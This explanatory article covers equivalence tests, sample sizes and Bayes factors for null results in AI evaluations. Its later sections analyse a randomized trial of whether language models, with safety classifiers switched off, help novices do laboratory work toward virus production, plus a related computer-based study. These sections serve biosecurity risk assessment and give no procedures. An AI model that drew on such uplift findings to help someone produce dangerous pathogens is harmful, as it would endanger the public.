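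The team can claim equivalence if both z-statistics exceed 1.645, because both one-sided p-values are then below 0.05. The larger of the two p-values is the p-value for the whole procedure.

In one of the possible results described earlier, 20 items passed only with the instruction and 20 passed only without it. The observed difference is zero, but the standard error is 3.16 points, so both statistics equal 5/3.16 = 1.58 and the p-value is 0.057. The team therefore cannot claim equivalence.

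A 90% confidence interval gives the same answer. Both statistics exceed 1.645 exactly when this interval, d ± 1.645 SE, lies inside the margin. Here it runs from −5.2 to +5.2 points, which is slightly too wide. The risk of a false claim is still 5%, not 10%. The true difference can't be both a loss of 5 points and a gain of 5 points, so only one of the tests can go wrong, and each has a 5% risk.

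*TextSeal* (2026) reports a similar near miss. The researchers tested a watermark, a hidden signal that identifies text as a model's output, and asked people in five languages whether they preferred text with or without it. With a margin of 5 points, the preferences were equivalent in four languages, but in Arabic the upper limit was 5.2 points and the p-value was 0.062. Pawel and colleagues advise against giving much weight to whether such a p-value is above or below 0.05, since 0.049 and 0.051 provide nearly the same evidence.

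The table applies a 3-point margin to four possible results. A result can be both significant and equivalent, or neither.

| Items | Pass only with / only without the instruction | Difference | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 / 20 | 0 | −5.2 to +5.2 | No | No |
| 200 | 10 / 30 | −10 points | −15.1 to −4.9 | Yes | No |
| 2,000 | 100 / 100 | 0 | −1.2 to +1.2 | No | Yes |
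| 5,000 | 200 / 300 | −2 points | −2.7 to −1.3 | Yes | Yes |

*NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, contains results like the one with 5,000 items. Four models scored significantly differently in the two languages, but by no more than 4.8 points, well inside the researchers' margin of 10. *NOLLI* calls the languages distinguishable but equivalent in practice. Someone choosing a model for Korean users might think 4.8 points matters, and would then need a smaller margin.

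### Choosing the margin

The margin should depend on what someone will do with the result. The team might accept a 3-point loss in the pass rate if the cautionary instruction prevents dangerous advice, but even 1 point may be too much if the instruction has only a minor benefit.

Researchers justify their margins in different ways. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 points to compare eight models in its top group, because that group is 30 to 48 points away from the next one and a 5-point difference would hardly affect anyone's choice of model. It also reports results for margins of 3 and 7 points. In the translation study, Kim and colleagues chose 3 points partly because annotators usually disagree by more than that. This is a weaker reason, because disagreement about single ratings can average out over thousands of ratings and leave a small difference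 that still matters.

A modest change in the margin can reverse the conclusion. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares ways of choosing which parts of a model process each token. With a margin of 0.02 in the model's loss, 5 of 10 pairs of designs were equivalent, and with 0.03 all 10 were. The researchers also tried 0.05, which they call generous. Their control, a design that was clearly better than the others, had an advantage of 0.033, with a 90% interval from 0.025 to 0.041. That interval lies entirely within the 0.05 margin, so the control would also have counted as equivalent.

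If the team chooses the margin after seeing the data, passing does not show that the difference is negligible, because every set of data passes at some margin. With 20 discordant pairs in each direction, for example, the team could pick 5.3 points and pass. Without a margin set in advance, the team can only report which effects the data exclude, in this case changes of more than about 5.2 points.

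Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, make this distinction. They studied what happens when a newer version of a judge model replaces an older one, and whether giving both versions the same facts narrows the gap between their scores. The facts changed the gap by 0.06 standard deviations, and the data excluded changes of 0.143 or more. Because the researchers calculated that figure from the data, they call it an exclusion bound and do not claim equivalence. Such bounds can be wide. In another of their tests, the bound for a correlation across 40 proposals was 0.41, so a moderate relationship remained possible.

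The data can also exclude all but such a small difference that the choice of margin hardly matters. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal computation of eight models and asked them whether anything had changed. The models' responses ranked an altered run above an unaltered one 50.07% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and the data excluded an advantage of 0.15 percentage points or more. A model trained to report such changes scored nearly 100%, so the test could detect the ability. The result applies only to the answers Ferrara scored. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its stated confidence distinguished altered from unaltered runs 64.7% of the time.

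### How many items does an equivalence test need?

To plan an equivalence test, the team has to allow for chance differences in both directions. Suppose the true difference is zero. The test fails if the observed difference comes within 1.645 standard errors of either limit of the margin. For 80% power, the team can accept failure 20% of the time, or 10% on each side. An estimate lands more than 1.28 standard errors above its true value 10% of the time, so the margin must equal 1.645 + 1.28 standard errors. With pass or fail scores, this gives

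number of items = (1.645 + 1.28)² × discordant share / margin²

For a 3-point margin and 10% discordant pairs, the answer is 8.56 × 0.10/0.03², or about 950 items.

| Margin | 10% discordant | 20% discordant | 40% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 340 | 690 | 1,370 |
| 3 points | 950 | 1,900 | 3,810 |
| 2 points | 2,140 | 4,280 | 8,560 |
| 1 point | 8,560 | 17,130 | 34,260 |

With the same discordant share, detecting a true difference of 3 points would take about 870 items, slightly fewer than it takes to show that a difference is smaller than 3 points. The gap is usually much larger in practice, because the margin is often smaller than the effect researchers hoped to find, and halving the margin quadruples the number of items.

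These figures are minimums because they assume the true difference is zero. If the instruction lowers the score by 1 point, the true difference is only 2 points from the edge of a 3-point margin, so the team needs about 1,550 items. If it lowers the score by 3 points, the test should fail to show equivalence 95% of the time, however many items the team adds.

### What a claim of no loss requires

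Developers often compress models by storing their weights with fewer bits, then describe the loss of quality as negligible. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 such claims from research papers, model descriptions and software documentation. None stated in advance how large a loss would count as negligible. Ten included no number, and the other six included only a measured result, such as the percentage of the original score that the compressed model kept.

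None of the 16 sources published item-by-item results for the tasks behind its claim, so outsiders could not run a paired test. Five reported too little to assess numerically. Singh applied a 2-point margin to the remaining 11 and estimated their discordant shares from similar public comparisons. By that calculation, ten had used enough items and one was borderline. The main problem was missing information, and Singh does not suggest that any of the claims is false.

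However, Singh's sample sizes are too low for the stated 80% power. The formula uses 0.84 instead of the 1.28 used in the calculation above. This allows a 20% failure rate on each side, so the power is only 60% if the true difference is zero. For a 3-point margin and 10% discordant pairs, the formula gives 687 items instead of 950. Reaching 80% power requires about 1.4 times Singh's figures, and some of the ten claims might then fall short of the required sample size.

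The study also shows that identical scores are not enough to establish that the difference is close to zero. Singh collected 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The two scores were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models had answered different items correctly. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. The measured difference is zero, but its 90% interval runs from about −6.9 to +6.9 points, so the data do not establish equivalence even within 5 points.

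Many of these comparisons were too small to support any conclusion. Among older compressed models, 4.9% of comparisons passed an equivalence test with a 2-point margin and 26.5% showed a significant difference, while 69.2% did neither. Newer compressed models from one company changed fewer answers, but 77.7% of their comparisons still did neither.

Harder questions can have a lower discordant share. In Singh's data, the typical share was 14.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 4.8% on GPQA, a harder set of science questions. An equivalence test on MMLU would therefore need almost three times as many items as one on GPQA.

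Testing more items does not remove every kind of uncertainty. Singh also compared two compression methods, GPTQ and AWQ, which use a small sample of text to decide how to compress a model. On 1,000 mathematics problems, one model's average scores under the two methods differed by 0.58 points, although 17.7% of pairs were discordant. Showing equivalence within 2 points would take about 3,800 problems at 80% power. But when Singh repeated the compression with five different text samples, which method scored higher depended on the sample in 5 of 8 combinations of model and benchmark. A large set of problems can show that two particular compressed models score alike, but a claim about the methods also requires repeating the compression with new text samples.

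### When all 200 pairs match

Because its estimated standard error is zero, the team's actual result would pass the usual equivalence test at any margin, however small. An exact calculation avoids this problem. Let u be the true share of discordant pairs among items like the team's. If the items are independent, the probability of finding none in 200 is (1 − u)²⁰⁰. The team looks for the value of u that makes this probability 5%:

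u = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) = 0.0149

If more than about 1.5% of pairs were discordant, the team would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing all 200 pairs match. So 1.5% is a one-sided 95% upper bound on the discordant share. The two pass rates cannot differ by more than the discordant share, and they differ by that much only if every discordant item changes in the same direction. The difference is therefore at most about 1.5 points in either direction, which is inside a 3-point margin but not a 1-point margin. A bound of 1 point would take 299 matching pairs. When every pair matches, the team can estimate the bound quickly by dividing 3 by the number of pairs.

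The exact method is also safer when few pairs are discordant. With one discordant pair in 200, the ordinary 90% interval would extend to only 1.3 points, which is less than the bound for no discordant pairs. The exact upper bound on the discordant share is 2.35%.

If the 200 questions come from 40 templates, as in the earlier example, they may not be independent. In the worst case, all five versions of a template behave alike, so the team effectively has 40 items and the bound rises to 7.2 points. The team cannot estimate the similarity within templates from its results, because every paired difference is zero, so it is more cautious to count templates instead of questions. The bound also applies only to questions like these, so 200 questions about medicine would not put a bound on the instruction's effect on programming.

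The bound's main limitation is that it describes only the recorded verdicts, so it would hold even if a script had scored the same file twice. Even when the script works, the judge's errors can shrink the recorded difference. With the multiplier of 0.60 from the earlier example, a difference of 1.5 points in the recorded pass rate corresponds to 2.5 points in the share of answers that deserve to pass. The team should therefore calculate this bound only after checking the prompts, the stored answers and the judge.

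### A narrow interval and a claim from three runs

Psychological theories disagree about whether praise or threats should make a language model less accurate. *Sticks and Stones*, by Joshi, Sharma and colleagues, compared positive and negative wording of the same questions, using five models and four reasoning benchmarks. Over 28,000 trials, including some with neutral wording, the difference between positive and negative wording was +0.04 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to +0.42. The whole interval lies within half a point of zero, so the result would pass an equivalence test with that margin. It also excludes an average effect as large as the 2 to 5 points that earlier research had reported on comparable tasks. However, opposite effects in different models could still cancel out in the average.

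The precise null result applies only to the comparison between positive and negative wording. Emotional wording may still have an effect, because scores were 1.3 to 1.4 points lower with either kind than with neutral wording, with a p-value of about 0.06 after correction for multiple tests.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) provides much weaker support for a claim of equivalence. It tested whether telling a model to reason for longer helps it solve puzzles that involve swapping neighboring items in a list. Across twelve models the gain was 0.6 to 1.2 points, and the results passed equivalence tests with a 5-point margin. But each test used only three average scores per condition, from three runs at temperature zero. The runs differed mainly because of small variations in the computing system, so they show how repeatable a score is but little about how much the effect varies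 between puzzles.

Three differences also give a poor estimate of the standard error, so the 90% interval uses a multiplier of 2.92 instead of 1.645. Guo and colleagues could not run a paired test because they had not linked their results for individual puzzles across conditions, and they call their claim of equivalence suggestive.

The paper's conclusion may still be right. GPT-4o solved 28.3% of the harder puzzles without the instruction and 29.1% with it. If those percentages came from 2,000 independent puzzles in each condition, an unpaired 90% interval for the difference would run from about −1.5 to +3.1 points, well inside the margin. Results for individual puzzles would be better evidence than three averages, even if they weren't paired across conditions.

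### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor measures how strongly the data favor one hypothesis over another. Here it is the probability of the data if there is no effect, divided by their probability if there is one. A factor of 5 means the data are five times as likely if there is no effect as if there is one, so someone who thought both hypotheses equally likely beforehand should give odds of 5 to 1 in favor of no effect. A factor below 1 favors an effect. By convention, a factor of 3 is substantial evidence for no effect and 10 is strong evidence.

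"There is an effect" is too vague to predict any data, so researchers have to specify which effects they consider plausible. A common choice is a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation s. The formula that Pawel and colleagues give then becomes

Bayes factor = √(1 + s²/SE²) × exp(−½ × (d²/SE²) × s²/(s² + SE²))

The table shows how much the answer depends on s.

| Result | s = 3 points | s = 10 points | s = 30 points |
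|---|---|---|---|
| 200 items, 20 pass only with the instruction and 20 only without | 1.4 | 3.3 | 9.5 |
| 200 items, 14 only with and 26 only without | 0.58 | 0.63 | 1.6 |
| 2,000 items, 100 only with and 100 only without | 4.4 | 14 | 42 |

With 20 discordant pairs in each direction, the evidence for no effect ranges from negligible to almost strong, depending only on s. When s is 30, the rival hypothesis mostly predicts large effects, so a difference of zero counts heavily against it. But that does little to show whether the instruction lowers the score by 3 points. With the 14-to-26 split, s even determines which hypothesis the data favor. Researchers should choose s, like the equivalence margin, from knowledge of the subject and before they see the data. The formula does not work for the team's 200 matching pairs, because the standard error is zero.

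Pawel and colleagues applied both methods to the 15 null results from the cancer replication project. Four passed the equivalence test with a margin of 0.74 standard deviations, whereas conventions in clinical research correspond to margins of only 0.12 to 0.14. The margin would have to exceed 2 standard deviations to match the project's own count of 11 successes. Only one of the 15 had a Bayes factor above 3 in both the original study and the repeat. For most of the others, the data gave no substantial evidence for or against an effect.

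The null result that passed by Bayes factor, with values of 5 and 4.1, narrowly failed the equivalence test because the original study had a p-value of 0.06. The reverse happened with three effects from a much larger study, whose data were precise enough to count against an effect of exactly zero but were compatible with effects inside the margin. The two methods can disagree because this kind of Bayes factor tests whether the effect is exactly zero, while an equivalence test checks whether it is small enough to ignore. The team would accept a tiny loss, so it needs an answer to the second question.

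Pawel and colleagues also examined four null results from replication projects in psychology and philosophy. Bayes factors supported no effect in three of them. The fourth was the only one that passed an equivalence test in both the original study and the repeat. The Bayes factors may have supported no effect partly because of the effect sizes the researchers assumed were likely if an effect existed. They used a standard deviation of 2 on a transformed scale for correlations, which assumes about a one-in-three chance of a correlation stronger than 0.96. The Bayes factors stayed above 3 with a standard deviation of about 1, but that still assumes the same chance of a correlation stronger than 0.76. Someone who expected correlations of around 0.2 would find much weaker evidence for no effect in the same data.

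## What did a null result from a large trial of AI help in laboratory work establish?

The same checks apply when people, instead of a model, work under two conditions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether language models help novices do laboratory work. The question matters for policy because models had begun to outscore experts on biology tests, and if they also helped untrained people in the lab, they might help someone make a dangerous virus.

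Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial from June to August 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. An independent statistician assigned them at random to two groups. The 76 people in the internet group could use search engines, videos and textbooks, but no language models. The 77 in the model group could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone worked on five tasks that used low-risk materials, without human guidance, for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

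The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the model group (5.2%) completed all three. The one-sided p-value was 0.76, so the trial gave no evidence that models helped.

The researchers registered this outcome in advance, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from. The researchers later switched to a statistical test better suited to rare successes, and after the trial ended they lowered the success threshold for virus production. They made both changes before learning who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the changes to favor a particular result.

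### Did the participants use the models?

People in a control group can break the rules by using AI, which is easy to get. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of such studies. (Hong also co-authored the interview study.) One interviewee expected more cheating than in drug trials, where control patients can rarely get the drug.

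Active Site blocked language models on the study's devices and network. Afterward, 65 of the 76 people in the internet group said they had never used an AI tool during the study. Two said they had used one once, two said occasionally, and seven gave no answer. Excluding the four who reported using one did not change the conclusions. Even if those four and the seven who gave no answer had all benefited from models as much as the model group did, the measured difference would have shrunk by only about a seventh. These are self-reports, but only a lot of undisclosed use could have hidden a large effect.

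The model group used the models, averaging 23 prompts per person per day. But individual use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens over the trial, and 40% of the group had no recorded image uploads, although photographs might have helped the models diagnose problems. The records omit images sent to Claude, which the researchers could not export. Everyone had received four hours of training in using language models, yet both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

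If the models were useful but many people used them badly, heavier users should have done better. Hong and colleagues checked this for cell culture, the only core task with enough successes to analyze. They found no significant relationship between use and success, which they take as evidence against a simple link. But the estimate is too imprecise to support much of a conclusion. An increase of one standard deviation in use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 2.73. People who were struggling may also have asked for more help, which would hide a benefit.

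The available models changed during the trial. The group gained access to GPT-5 on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the end. Paskov and colleagues point out that such a change can leave the comparison fair if it reaches the whole group at once. However, the result then describes a changing set of models, and the trial provides little evidence about GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1 specifically.

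### All three tasks, or one step at a time

An all-or-nothing outcome suits the policy question, because someone who fails at any core task cannot make the virus. It also produces a floor effect, because a model could help people get much further without helping them finish. The trial also measured partial progress in several ways, with some analyses better protected against chance findings than others.

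The researchers had planned to compare success on individual tasks. The model group did better on four of the five, including the warm-up task. The largest gap was in cell culture, where 69% succeeded with models and 55% without (p = 0.06). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 80% and 63% (p = 0.03). This second result is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests, because the researchers used one-sided tests and did not correct for testing several tasks, and because selecting people by attendance can undo the balance that random assignment created. A planned exploratory analysis also found that the model group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average.

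Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into 22 steps in an exploratory analysis. The model group had a higher completion rate than the other group on every step except the last one in molecular cloning. (Active Site's public summary gives 16 of 17 steps.) The steps are not independent, because anyone who reached the fifth step of a task had already passed the first four, and nobody could start virus production without first succeeding at cell culture. If a few more people in the model group started a task, that lead could persist through every later step. The result is therefore less surprising than it would be if each step were a separate coin toss, in which case the probability of a lead on at least 21 of 22 would be about 5 in a million.

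A regression used only the furthest step each person reached in a task, which avoids counting the same lead repeatedly. It estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further, which is moderate evidence of some benefit. The results also depend on where the researchers set the threshold for each step. For virus production, the model group led on a step with a low threshold but was slightly behind (13.0% against 13.2%) on the planned intermediate milestone, which had a higher threshold.

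The trial had no positive control, such as a third group with a human instructor, to show how much effective help would have raised the success rates. There is some indirect evidence that the cell culture task could detect a relevant difference between people, because those with higher scores on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at it. Too few people completed the other tasks for the researchers to repeat this analysis on them.

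### Why the trial had less power than planned

The researchers had planned for 90% power, based on pilot work that suggested 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core tasks. The table compares their assumptions with the results.

| Outcome | Internet group, assumed → observed | Model group, assumed → observed | Observed difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
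| Cell culture | 53% → 55% | 58% → 69% | +13.6 points (−1.8 to +28.1) |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% → 18% | 85.5% → 16% | −2.8 points (−14.9 to +9.2) |
| Virus production | 42% → 12% | 63% → 18% | +6.3 points (−5.2 to +17.8) |
| All three | 18.8% → 6.6% | 40.4% → 5.2% | −1.4 points (−9.9 to +6.9) |

The assumption for cell culture in the internet group was nearly right, but cloning and virus production were far harder than expected. Only nine people completed all three tasks, so chance strongly influenced the result. Two more successes would have put the model group ahead. The model group would have needed 13 successes against the internet group's five for a significant result, a rate about 2.6 times as high.

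Hong and colleagues recalculated the power using the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, and report about 36% power for an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. The odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, so these ratios correspond to success rates of about 12% and 17%. The calculation does not use the observed difference between the groups, so it is not the observed power that Hoenig and Heisey criticize.

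Even these figures may be too high. A calculation based on Fisher's exact test, which the trial used, gives about 24% and 59%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need at least 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as this one had.

### What the result excludes

The trial excluded a large effect measured in percentage points, but not one measured as a ratio. The 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from a loss of 9.9 percentage points to a gain of 6.9, which rules out anything like the 21.6-point gain in the planning assumptions. The model group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The planning assumptions imply a ratio of 2.15, which is well inside that interval.

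Both calculations are correct. They give different impressions because so few people succeeded without models that even doubling the rate would have added only 6.6 percentage points. The result is reassuring about how likely a typical novice is to succeed with a model, because the 95% interval for the model group's success rate runs from about 2% to 13%. But the trial does not rule out that models more than double the number of people who can do this work.

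After the trial, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model to get a more precise estimate. The model assumes that the effects on different tasks are related, so each task's result helps estimate the effects on the others. The estimate is that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches that of the earlier interval by coincidence.) The model gives an 85.5% probability of some benefit. For all three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

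These estimates use more of the data, but they come from an unplanned analysis that assumes the tasks are similar enough to combine. They make a modest benefit more plausible than a very large one. They do not establish that there was a benefit, since both intervals include 1, or that any benefit was too small to matter, since both include 2.

### Should the trial have changed people's estimates of the risk?

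A null result can still be informative if people expected something else. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict this trial's result before it was known. Thirty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and the rest were experts in biosecurity or virology.

| | Internet group | Model group |
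|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial's intervals exclude the 15-point gain implied by the median forecasts, but not the implied ratio of 2.25. Virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, mainly because they greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed without models.

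The forecasters also estimated the probability that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 who answered a second survey lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small reduction seems reasonable, because the trial was strong evidence against the gain most forecasters had expected but weak evidence against a smaller one.

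In an essay published by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, a researcher who worked on the trial defends its value for policy. Experts had disagreed about how well novices would do without help, and having a baseline will make it easier to interpret a gain of, say, 15 points in a future trial. The researcher accepts that the trial may have underestimated what people could achieve in the real world, where they would have more time to learn to use the models and others might build better tools around them. Hong and colleagues give similar reasons for not treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

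The trial also tested only part of what a real attempt would involve. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory with all the materials, and they did each task separately. Hong and colleagues therefore warn that the results do not show whether novices could set up a working laboratory or complete a whole project without more expertise or resources. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed points out that finding no benefit on one route to misuse does not rule out a benefit on routes the study left out. Results for novices also do not apply to experts, who may be better at recognizing when a model is wrong.

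### Why a computer-based study found a large effect

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a large benefit. In the study, 57 novices solved biology problems on a computer, either with several language models or with the internet alone. Ten had no science background and answered written questions, alternating between the two conditions. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and they typically completed one longer task under one condition.

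The novices' accuracy rose about three and a half times, from about 5% without models to over 17% with them. The study describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The laboratory result is an odds ratio of 0.78, with an approximate interval from 0.2 to 3.0, so an effect as large as 4.16 would be hard to reconcile with the laboratory data.

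The two studies' results can both be right because the studies measured different things. The computer-based study usually measured answers that a model could write by itself, and models working alone often did better than novices using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 0.49 alone, while novices with models scored 0.25. A novice could therefore improve just by accepting the model's answer. In the laboratory, participants had to carry out the advice by hand, notice when something had gone wrong, and repeat the work. The models' advice on molecular cloning was also often wrong. The model group requested materials for that task sooner than the internet group but was no quicker to request the right ones.

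The computer-based study also had a null result, on a long virology task where the average score was 0.53 with models and 0.58 without. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models made no difference because everyone received the key scientific paper, so participants had to read rather than search for information. But they also disclose that they accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions. That omission remains a possible explanation until someone repeats the task with complete instructions.

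### Newer models

The trial measured help from models available in mid-2025. The essay from METR reports that four new frontier models came out during the trial, and it recommends running such trials about twice a year. This one cost $1.9 million, but the essay describes a shortage of skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to predict the results of future trials. After seeing the 2025 results, the median forecaster expected 7% of the model group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. If the internet group stayed at 6.6%, a trial of the same size would have less than a one-in-four chance of detecting the improvement forecast for 2030.
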